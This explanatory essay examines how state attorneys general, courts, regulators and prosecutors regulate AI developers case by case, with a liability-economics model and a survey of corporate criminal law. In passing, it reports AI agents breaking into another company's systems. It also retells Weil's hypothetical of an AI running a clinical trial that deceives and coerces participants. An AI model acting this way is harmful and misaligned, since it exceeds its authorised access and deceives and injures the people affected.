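# Prosecutors and courts as unplanned regulators of AI developers

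## The routes by which law reaches AI developers

Most of the laws that bind AI developers were written before their products existed. Criminal codes, consumer-protection statutes, data-protection law and product liability (which makes producers pay when a defective product hurts someone) can all apply to a chatbot or an image generator. The prosecutors, judges and agency staff who apply these laws to AI end up deciding, case by case, how developers may build, test and sell their systems.

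On Wednesday 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a court of their own state. An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on the state's behalf. The eight states share counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in their complaints. But the states filed separately, so a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, and another in Mason County, West Virginia, may each have to decide much the same question. Four suits by private individuals and a proposed class action brought the total to thirteen new complaints in two days. Florida had already sued in June, and California followed in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’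 in new lawsuit* (2026). All of these cases are at an early stage, and OpenAI has yet to answer the allegations at trial.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safe ChatGPT is, which is an ordinary claim under statutes against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The remedies they seek are less ordinary. Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked a court for an order that would stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). People would call either condition a licensing regime for AI if a legislature adopted it, but here a trial judge would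 impose it on one company under a consumer-protection statute. An "unplanned regulator" is a prosecutor, court or agency that applies a general law to something a developer has already done and thereby sets terms for what developers do next.

Prosecutors and courts are unplanned regulators in the sense that legislatures did not write the laws they use with AI developers in mind. The Kansas legislature, for example, passed its consumer-protection act in 1973. The people using these laws may still be regulating deliberately. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, so he at least knows that he is filling a gap.

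### Five routes

Prosecutions and lawsuits impose after-the-fact liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm that has already happened. An advance rule applies to everyone it covers before any harm occurs. A regulator's decision in a single case falls between the two, because it concerns one company but can come before anyone is harmed.

| Route | Who starts it | What the enforcer must prove | Standard of proof | Remedy |
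|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | Police or a prosecutor | A crime in the code, usually including a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison for individuals, fines for individuals and companies |
| Private damages suit | An injured user, a family or a class of users | A defect or carelessness, an injury, and a causal link between them | More likely than not | Money for the harm; in the US sometimes punitive damages on top |
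| Civil suit by a government | An attorney general or another public body | Breach of a statute, or a wrong against the public at large | Usually more likely than not | Civil penalties, and an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop) |
| Case decision by a regulator | The agency, on its own initiative or after a complaint | Breach of the statute that the agency enforces | The agency's own findings, open to challenge in court | Corrective order, in many countries also a fine |
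| Advance rule | A legislature, or an agency with powers from a statute | Nothing when the rule is made; later, only that a company broke it | That of whichever route enforces the rule | A general duty, with penalties for breach |

A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a damages award. A jury that thinks it 70 per cent likely that a chatbot's replies led to a death must side with the family on that point in a damages suit, but must acquit if a criminal case turns on the same point. A prosecutor must also prove that a person or a company had a guilty state of mind, because a model cannot stand trial.

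Private plaintiffs usually have the most trouble proving causation, because they have to connect one person's injury to one feature of the product. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*, a law firm's alert to its clients, describes most product-liability suits against generative-AI companies as wrongful-death claims, in which plaintiffs commonly plead both strict liability and negligence. In the strict-liability claim, they argue that the product had a design defect (a flaw in the whole product line, not just one unit) or came without a warning of a known danger, and in principle the developer's good intentions do not matter. To show negligence, they argue that the developer took less care than a reasonable firm would have taken.

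A government suing under a consumer-protection statute avoids much of this difficulty. In most states it can win by proving that a company made statements likely to mislead, without identifying a person who believed them and was harmed. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, said her state's law lets her act on behalf of all the Iowans a company has hurt. Some states add claims based on judge-made law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Arkansas pleads negligence, defective design and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares).

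Regulators can often act without a jury and, at first, without a court. The agency collects documents, makes findings and issues an order, which the company can then challenge in court. Data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law, work this way across Europe. For the most serious breaches of the EU's data-protection regulation, they can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has its own administrative process. Also on 14 October, it reportedly sent OpenAI and its rival Anthropic demands, each more than fifty pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards.

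White & Case cites recent statutes in California, Washington and Oregon as examples of advance rules. These statutes require chatbot operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, to guard against replies that could induce suicidal thoughts, and to take extra precautions when they suspect that the user is a minor. Advance rules still depend on the other routes for enforcement. Washington and Oregon let private plaintiffs sue under their statutes, and Montana's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the state's privacy act. Legislatures also change how the older routes work, as California did with A.B. 316, which prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

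Standards of proof matter only when a case reaches judgment, and most civil cases settle first. Much of the pressure comes earlier, before an enforcer has proved anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a news release from August, announced a subpoena about the break-in. Fifteen states also wrote to OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General, who led them, published their demand that it stop the tests behind the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Such a letter is not legally binding, but a temporary injunction is, for as long as the case is pending. To get one, a plaintiff typically has to persuade the judge that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair.

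### Why old laws carry the load

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal statutes, and American courts presume that a new civil statute applies only to later conduct. A court that hears a case about a death in 2024 will therefore mostly apply the law of 2024, even if the legislature has passed new statutes since. Legislatures have also passed few AI laws compared with the number they have debated. *AI Regulation Report*, a student paper from the University of Florida (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), cites a count of 1,080 AI-related bills across the United States in 2025, most of which did not become law. Kobach, who was justifying a lawsuit, said that over 150 bills were pending in Congress and that the vast majority had not even had a committee vote.

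The old statutes are also general. A ban on deceptive trade practices is not limited to particular technologies, so it covers chatbots as well as used-car lots. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, says, "No law has an AI exemption."

Existing law covers AI, but a claim under it can still fail. Chelle and Ahmad find that courts rule consistently on employment discrimination, holding employers responsible for biased results even when software produced them, but much less consistently on speech and privacy. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, in part because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors.

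Federal politics gives the states another reason to rely on general statutes. White & Case describe a US Department of Justice task force whose job is to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and a White House proposal for a light national standard that would displace, or pre-empt, many of them. A fifty-year-old consumer-protection act is probably harder to challenge or pre-empt than a new AI statute. Lawsuits under such acts are also easy for other states to copy. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents Kentucky's complaint as a template for other states to adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws.

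### How deciding a case regulates

The law professor Solow-Niederman (2024) argues in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that courts already regulate AI when they decide AI disputes. She uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's definition of regulation as the constraining effect of an action or policy, "whether intended by anyone or not". This definition is so wide that a supplier raising the price of chips would arguably meet it too, so meeting it does not show that courts regulate much, or well. The substance of her argument lies in two mechanisms.

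One route is judge-made law. A court adopts a general principle to resolve a dispute, and later courts apply it to other parties. How much the principle constrains them depends on how strictly later judges follow precedent and how rigid the principle is. A ruling that a chatbot must end any conversation about methods of suicide would leave developers far less discretion than a ruling that it must respond reasonably.

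The other mechanism is incentive, which works even without a court ruling. A developer sees what a competitor pays and changes its own product to avoid paying the same. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion and adopt safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children. The measures bound only Meta, but the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

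Solow-Niederman based her argument on fourteen private suits filed by 1 October 2023, most of them about copyright. The argument seems to apply at least as well to suits by attorneys general, because they explicitly ask courts for orders about future conduct.

The effect of a single case also depends on the legal system. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, the decisions of higher courts bind the lower courts beneath them, so an appeal ruling about one chatbot governs similar cases that later come before those courts. A trial ruling in Iowa binds no other court, and even Iowa's supreme court cannot bind a Kansas judge on the meaning of Kansas law. In civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, the code is the main source of law and earlier decisions are more persuasive than binding, though lower courts usually follow the highest ones. Article 5 of the French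 Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. In France, an investigating judge takes over the most serious and complex criminal cases, gathers evidence for and against the suspect, and decides whether to send the case to trial. Germany, though also a civil-law country, has abolished that role, and in the United States the prosecutor runs the investigation. American juries can add punitive damages to compensation, while courts in most civil-law countries award only compensation, and judges set the amount. A lawsuit that seriously threatens a developer in Florida might therefore be a minor expense in Lyon, where a criminal inquiry or a data-protection fine is the larger risk.

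### Five questions about incentives

Even heavy legal pressure may not give a developer a good reason to build a safer system. Whether it does depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to every route.

1. Can a developer predict what the law requires? An operator that reads California's chatbot statute knows that it has to disclose the use of AI. Under a ban on "unfair" practices it has to guess what a judge will consider unfair some years later.

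2. Does the conduct that the enforcer punishes cause the harm? Bernard and Hendrix identify unfounded claims of safety as the primary charge in the eight state suits. A company could meet that charge by toning down its marketing and shipping the same model.

3. Is the penalty in proportion to the harm? Consumer statutes often set a penalty for each violation, and a great deal then turns on how the court counts. Florida's maximum is generally $10,000 for a wilful violation. If a misleading safety claim reaches a million Floridians, that could mean $10,000 for one claim or $10 billion for a million deceived users, and neither figure measures how many people came to harm.

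4. Do different enforcers ask for compatible things? Arizona faults OpenAI for inadequate age verification, while Florida wants the company to minimise the data it collects from minors. A developer can perhaps satisfy both, but checking someone's age usually means collecting something about them.

5. Does the answer come while the product is still in use? OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the allegations in the October suits may concern earlier events. The states doubt that the newer version is any safer. Florida filed its suit on 1 June and its motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology policy, lists both as under deliberation. By the time a court rules on the full case, the version of ChatGPT in the complaint may be one that nobody can open any more.

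## How the risk of liability changes spending on safety

A simple economic model gives a precise way to ask whether a penalty is in proportion to the harm and whether a developer can predict what the law requires. Economists developed the model in the 1970s with drivers, railways and polluting factories in mind. In it, a company compares the cost of being careful with the damages it expects to pay, and does whatever is cheaper overall.

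### The basic model

Let x be what a developer spends on care: testing, safeguards, monitoring, a slower release. Let p(x) be the probability that the product then causes harm, which falls as x rises, and let L be the size of the loss. Society bears the cost of the care as well as the expected harm, so the best x is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L

Suppose that a developer that spends x on safety has a probability p(x) = 0.5e^(−0.2x) of causing a loss L = 40, with x and L in millions of dollars. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare one legal failure with another. A developer that spends nothing has a 50 per cent chance of causing the $40 million loss, and each extra million cuts the remaining risk by about 18 per cent. The first million reduces the expected harm by $3.6 million, and each later million reduces it by less. Spending should stop where the last dollar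 of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, which happens when 4e^(−0.2x) = 1, so x = 5 ln 4, or about 6.9. The chance of harm is then 12.5 per cent, the expected harm is $5 million, and the total cost to society is $11.9 million, compared with $20 million if the developer spends nothing.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the whole loss whenever its product causes harm. Its costs are x + p(x)L, the same as society's, so it spends $6.9 million on care. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it spent less than the standard of care set by the court. If that standard is $6.9 million and the developer knows it, spending that amount means it owes no damages. Spending less would leave it with at least $11.9 million in care and expected damages, so it again spends $6.9 million. In the encyclopedia article *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) credits John Brown with proving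 both results in a 1973 paper.

The two rules can lead the developer to different decisions about whether to launch the product. Under negligence, a careful developer owes no damages, so it ignores the $5 million of expected harm that remains. It would launch a product worth $9 million even though it costs society $11.9 million. Shavell notes that the same difference arises for anything that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

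### Missing lawsuits and empty pockets

Suppose strict liability applies but victims sue over only 30 per cent of harms, because some never learn that an AI system contributed to their injury and others cannot afford a lawyer. The developer expects to pay $12 million for each loss of $40 million, so it spends 5 ln 1.2, or about $0.9 million, on safety, and the chance of harm rises to 42 per cent. The textbook remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of having to pay them. An award of 40/0.3, or $133 million, restores the expected payment to $40 million and safety spending to $6.9 million. This is the main economic argument for making a defendant pay more than the harm it caused.

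Larger awards don't increase a developer's spending on safety if it can't pay them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose that every victim sues but the developer can pay at most $10 million. The first dollar it spends on safety reduces its expected damages by one dollar, and every later dollar reduces them by less, so it spends nothing. A judgment for $133 million would not change its behaviour, because it would still lose only $10 million.

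A negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability when a developer is short of money but not destitute. A developer with $20 million to lose would spend only $3.5 million on safety under strict liability. Under negligence with a known standard, it would spend the full $6.9 million, because that frees it from liability and its cheapest alternative would cost $8.5 million. A developer with only $10 million to lose would ignore the standard.

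Some AI companies are already in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that AI tools for legal help often come from early-stage companies with limited funds, and that many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. The largest companies can pay very large claims, as Meta's $18 billion settlement showed, so they face this problem only when the harm is catastrophic.

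### When nobody knows the standard

A court usually decides what counted as reasonable care only after the harm. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled this by letting the company know only the probability of each possible standard. Craswell and Calfee published the same model in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Suppose that the possible standards follow a normal distribution centred on 6.9, so that courts are right on average. If R(x) is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be higher than x, the developer minimises

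x + R(x)p(x)L

It spends about 8.0 when the standard deviation is 1, which is more than is good for society, and about 5.5 when the standard deviation is 10, which is too little.

Extra care makes harm less likely, and it also makes a court less likely to find the developer liable if harm occurs. When care is at 6.9, the chance of being found liable is 50 per cent under either distribution. One more dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm, but the developer would have paid for that harm only half the time, so it saves 50 cents. If the standard deviation is 1, the same dollar saves the developer about another $2 by lowering the chance of a liability finding. The total saving is about $2.50, so the developer spends more on care. If the standard deviation is 10, the lower chance of liability saves only 20 cents, for a total of 70 cents, so the developer spends less.

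Raising care from 6.9 to 7.9 reduces the chance of being found liable from 50 to 16 per cent when the standard is nearly clear, but only from 50 to 46 per cent when it is vague. With these numbers, the effect changes direction at a standard deviation of about 4. A standard deviation of 10 is very vague, as it implies about a one-in-four chance that the court would excuse a developer that had spent nothing.

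Uncertainty can lead a company to overspend on safety because, if it falls slightly short of the negligence standard, it may have to pay for the whole accident, including the risk that would have remained if it had complied. Calfee and Craswell show that if courts charged a company only for the harm its shortfall added, uncertainty could lead to too little care but never to too much.

Their model also undermines the textbook multiplier. A developer that spends 6.9 escapes liability half the time, so the multiplier would double the damages. Doubling them raises spending to about 8.5 with the narrow distribution and 8.2 with the wide one. The multiplier works in the example of missing lawsuits because the developer's care doesn't affect who sues. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) compared several ways of setting penalties and found that the conventional formula generally fails under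 two of them. A fixed civil penalty for each violation, like Florida's, would be at the right level only by chance.

| Situation | Developer spends ($m) | Chance of harm | Total cost to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 6.9 | 12.5% | 11.9 |
| Strict liability, victims sue over 30% of harms | 0.9 | 42% | 17.6 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay at most 10 | 0 | 50% | 20.0 |
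| Negligence, standard deviation of 1 | 8.0 | 10% | 12.0 |
| Negligence, standard deviation of 10 | 5.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| Liability decided by a coin toss | 3.5 | 25% | 13.5 |

Vague standards do surprisingly little damage in this example. A court that decided cases at random would cost society about $1.5 million, compared with $5.7 million when victims don't sue for some harms and $8.1 million when the developer can't afford to pay damages. These differences depend on the numbers assumed. If victims sued for 70 per cent of harms, the loss from missing lawsuits would be only about $0.4 million. Still, the results suggest that critics of case-by-case enforcement may worry too much about erratic rulings and too little about harms that never reach a court.

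There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the companies in the model are indifferent to risk itself, and Calfee and Craswell show that companies that dislike risk lean further towards excessive care. Second, the table omits the loss from products that developers never launch. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable courts discourage companies from entering a market or innovating in the first place.

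According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of a theoretical paper, greater legal uncertainty hurts companies when enforcers are more likely to pursue those that stray furthest from the law. Attorneys general have limited staff, so they presumably choose targets this way at least some of the time.

### Liability or regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) gives four grounds for choosing between lawsuits for damages and rules set in advance.

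Liability leaves a company to decide how to be careful, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than an agency does. AI developers know their own models far better than any agency does. But to work out how much to spend on safety, they need to know how likely harm is at each level of spending, and for a new kind of model they may have only a rough guess.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer rules to liability. An agency that can block a launch can make a developer with $10 million spend $6.9 million on safety, which no damages award could do. The chance that a developer won't be sued is another reason to prefer rules, because an inspector doesn't have to wait for a victim to notice an injury and trace it to its source.

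Administrative cost mostly favours liability over regulation. At the best level of care, only one product in eight causes harm, so a court would examine one developer where an agency might have to inspect eight. Shavell (2012) develops this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell's encyclopedia article cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

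Shavell concludes that liability is appropriate for the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. General-purpose AI can cause both kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, the harm resembles a typical accident because the victim is identifiable and a large company can pay for the loss. If the same model helped someone make a biological weapon, there might be millions of victims, and the developer could not compensate them.

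*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. A regulator with imperfect information sets one minimum standard for companies with very different risks. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed that standard, which still binds companies that expect to avoid being sued or could not pay damages.

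*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about the legal standard alone, even when every victim sues and every company can pay. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum level of care and enforces it perfectly, and courts may demand more but never less. If a vague legal standard has led companies to spend too little on safety, the minimum raises their spending, but the regulator should set it below the level that would be right without liability.

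In the running example with a standard deviation of $10 million, a legal minimum of just $1.7 million raises spending from $5.5 million to $6.9 million. A court can no longer excuse a developer that did almost nothing, so the chance of liability at $6.9 million rises from 50 to about 71 per cent. A minimum of $6.9 million would raise spending too high, to $8.2 million. If the standard deviation is $1 million, the developer already spends too much, and any effective minimum makes the overspending worse.

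This argument for lenient rules depends on companies being able to pay damages. Liability gives the developer with $10 million no extra incentive to spend on safety, so its legal minimum would have to be the full 6.9. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that a company can comply with the rule and still lose in court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes give companies that comply a complete defence, to spare them the risk of mistaken verdicts. Legislators call such a provision a safe harbour, and in the model it removes any reason to do more than the rule requires.

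### Punitive damages for catastrophes

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way for courts to account for losses too large for any company to pay. Weil, a law professor, was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which, by Weil's account, treats damages suits as a stopgap until legislatures and agencies adopt proper rules.

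If an AI system causes a catastrophe, the developer goes bankrupt, or the courts may no longer function. Weil therefore proposes that courts impose punitive damages earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. These damages would equal the expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

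A $2 billion award makes the developer bear a $2 billion risk only if deployment was certain to lead to the smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that was one in ten, the developer could expect to pay only $200 million. Under the rule for missing lawsuits, the award would then have to be $20 billion, which might also be more than the developer could pay.

Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if such warning shots are rare, or if developers expect them to be. The scheme could also encourage a developer to eliminate the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil answers that the award should depend heavily on whether the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right test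 in principle, but a jury would have to judge how the two kinds of failure are related, which researchers may not know.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove against an AI developer. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and in Weil's example the award is 200 times as large. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy constitutional due process. According to the summary, there is also no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks a statute is more likely than a court ruling to change this, so governing AI through lawsuits would probably depend on legislatures acting first.

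The award also depends on an estimate of the risk. Weil argues that every policy for reducing AI risk assumes some view of how large the risk is, and that a jury at least has a real failure to examine. Weil is right about the jury, but overlooks how much more precise the estimate must be to set damages. A regulator might demand the same security test whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 or 0.02 per cent, but the award in Weil's example would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

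The most troubling objection is that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do both. Ramakrishnan makes this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents during a stage called discovery, so under Weil's scheme an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent could be worth $2 billion to the plaintiffs. Ordinary strict liability has less of this problem because the developer pays regardless of what it knew, but a punitive award based on estimated risk makes the memo decisive. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral outside experts must have the power to check that developers investigate their risks properly.

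Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes better account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Weil would reward those benefits with subsidies and make developers pay for all the harm. In Weil's view, negligence only requires safety practices that are already well established, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones. This is a serious advantage of strict liability, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. But a developer that discovers a new safety technique cannot keep all the gains, because rivals can copy the technique. Weil concedes in a blog post at LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability alone does not solve this problem.

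Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. Weil was still presenting the plan in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer that can observe how much care a developer takes will charge a premium of p(x)L, so the developer again minimises x + p(x)L and spends 6.9. If the insurer cannot observe this, the policy weakens the developer's incentive to take care. Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages, and where it does, the premium could not include the catastrophic risk that Weil most wants developers to pay for.

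In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks a suitable insurer is unlikely to emerge without government intervention. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommends a mandate limited to catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly.

### What the model leaves out

Real companies respond to more than expected damages, and empirical studies of doctors and manufacturers find responses to liability that differ widely in size.

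Reputation can partly substitute for liability. Customers who understand a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, and Shavell notes that if customers were perfectly informed, the developer would take the right amount of care without any liability. Bystanders don't have this influence because they don't buy the product. Trout adds that a disaster at one AI company could damage the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did for nuclear power. But the company that takes the risk bears only part of that damage, so concern for the industry's reputation restrains it less than it might seem.

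Competition usually pushes developers to spend less on safety. If every dollar of care also costs a developer a dollar of business because a rival launches first, care becomes twice as expensive, and the developer spends 3.5 instead of 6.9 even though the courts work perfectly. Trout describes frontier developers as in an existential race for market share. Courts cannot easily award damages for the harm that one company does by making another hurry. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI feels pressure to move faster and then releases something harmful, but no court would hold Meta liable.

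Slow courts also weaken the incentive. If a developer pays damages five years after the harm, without interest, and discounts future payments at 15 per cent a year, a $40 million award is worth about $20 million to it today. Spending falls to about 3.4. A developer can respond to a ruling long before a judge delivers it, but only if the developer has some idea what it will be. Weil points out that courts cannot announce their policies in advance, and that if AI capabilities advance very suddenly, the early cases may not finish in time to influence anyone.

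The model also assumes that a company acts like one person, who both makes the decisions and pays the damages. But the executive who decides on a launch may earn a bonus this year and leave before the trial, and any damages will come from the shareholders or an insurer. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for companies that cannot pay. A company with $10 million can pay no more than that for a $40 million loss, but this limit does not reduce the threat of prison for its chief executive.

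## Criminal investigations of AI developers and platforms

A criminal case can threaten the people who run a company as well as its money, but few prosecutors have taken an AI developer to trial. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and had announced no charges by late September. Paris prosecutors have been investigating the social network X since January 2025. Their investigation now also covers xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Elon Musk, who controls both companies, but it has not led to a trial. Chinese courts have sentenced eight people to prison for building services whose models produced obscene content. These outcomes differ largely because each prosecutor has to prove something different about the developer's state of mind.

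### From a complaint to a verdict

Many criminal cases start with a complaint. In Paris, it came from members of parliament (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). In Shanghai, a user reported a companion app called Alien Chat. Florida's case instead grew out of another prosecution, because the state already held the chat logs of a man accused of murder. At this stage, a company may not know it is under scrutiny, so it feels little pressure.

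A prosecutor can open an investigation on suspicion alone and, in the United States, without a judge's permission. The company then has to preserve its records and hire criminal lawyers. Its managers may need their own lawyers, since they might defend themselves by blaming the company or each other. If the prosecutor announces the investigation at a press conference, as Florida's attorney general did, customers and investors hear the accusation long before a court tests it. Florida's attorney general is elected and gets the publicity whether or not a charge follows.

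Prosecutors then collect evidence through subpoenas or searches. A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, gives a company time to object or negotiate, but a search does not. Florida's subpoenas cover OpenAI's policies on training its model to deal with users who threaten to harm themselves or others, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). Even if the criminal case goes no further, families and state governments can use discovery in their own lawsuits to try to obtain the documents the company gathered.

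The choice of offence determines what the prosecutor must prove. Complicity in a killing requires that somebody meant to help or at least knew they were helping. Manslaughter by gross negligence does not require intent to kill, but the negligence must have caused the death, and a gunman's deliberate decision to shoot usually breaks that causal link. Lying to the authorities or refusing a lawful demand is much easier to prove, because the company's own staff wrote the false report or the refusal. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged Cruise, a driverless-car company, with submitting a false report.

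A criminal charge can destroy a company before any verdict. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost most of its clients after a US indictment in 2002, and it had practically ceased to exist by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. Companies therefore have strong reasons to make a deal with prosecutors. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge but later drops it if the company meets conditions, which may include new safety procedures and an outside monitor. US federal prosecutors can offer one for almost any corporate crime. France and the UK limit theirs to certain offences, mainly financial ones such as corruption and fraud, so xAI could not count on one there in a case over sexual images.

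### Whose guilty mind?

Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets" or "counsels" a crime as if they had committed it. The state's standard jury instructions add that the helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". Without that intent, a person who sells a rifle to a stranger isn't guilty of a murder the stranger commits, and neither is a librarian who finds him a book about ammunition.

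Suppose a chatbot gives useful advice to someone who later commits a murder. The model has no intent that the law recognises, and no employee reads the reply before the user does. People at the company decided how to train the model, which safeguards to add and when to release it, but they made those decisions months earlier and for all users. They knew that some users would plan violence, as a telephone company knows that some callers will. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that this kind of general awareness did not make social networks liable for aiding a terrorist attack. The case was civil, but the court drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

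Prosecution is much easier if someone at the company saw the particular conversation. A reviewer who reads a user's plan for a shooting and does nothing knows about a specific crime. Doing nothing still isn't intent, and in most places it isn't a crime without a duty to act, but a jury might see it differently if the company went on serving the user. Developers therefore have a reason not to monitor conversations, since a prosecutor could later use what they learn against them. Courts partly correct for this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that rule applies only if someone had a suspicion and chose not to check it.

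A prosecutor who finds a guilty employee still has to attribute that person's state of mind to the company. Countries do this quite differently.

| Rule | Whose conduct counts | What the prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Any employee or agent acting within the job and at least partly to benefit the company | That person's guilty mind |
| US states that follow the Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute | For most serious crimes, the board or a high-ranking manager | That they ordered, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime |
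| France | A governing body or representative of the company, acting on its behalf | That person's guilty mind; for complicity, knowing help |
| UK, traditional rule | A person who is the company's "directing mind and will" | That person's guilty mind |
| UK, economic crimes since December 2023 | A senior manager acting within their authority | That manager's guilty mind |
| UK, "failure to prevent" offences | An employee, agent or other "associated person" who commits the crime to benefit the company or its clients | Only the associated person's crime; the company must then prove that it had proper procedures |

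The American federal rule, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1909, is the broadest of those that require a guilty mind. Under it, a company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed instructions. Some federal courts also combine what several employees knew. If one OpenAI researcher knew that the model gave tactical advice and another employee knew that a certain user was dangerous, such a court could treat the company as knowing both facts. But Florida's law on accomplices requires an intention to help, and combining employees' knowledge doesn't create one.

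France's criminal code makes companies liable for crimes that their governing bodies or representatives commit on their behalf, and the country's highest court expects judges to identify which body or representative committed the crime. Prosecutors can also charge an executive alongside the company. The code defines an accomplice as someone who "knowingly" helps commit a crime.

British courts long made it hard to convict large companies. In 1971 the House of Lords, then the highest court, acquitted the Tesco supermarket chain over a misleading price because the branch manager at fault was too junior for his actions to count as the company's own. The same reasoning would help a large AI developer, where hundreds of people contribute to a release. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023, and a 2025 government bill proposed extending the change to all crimes.

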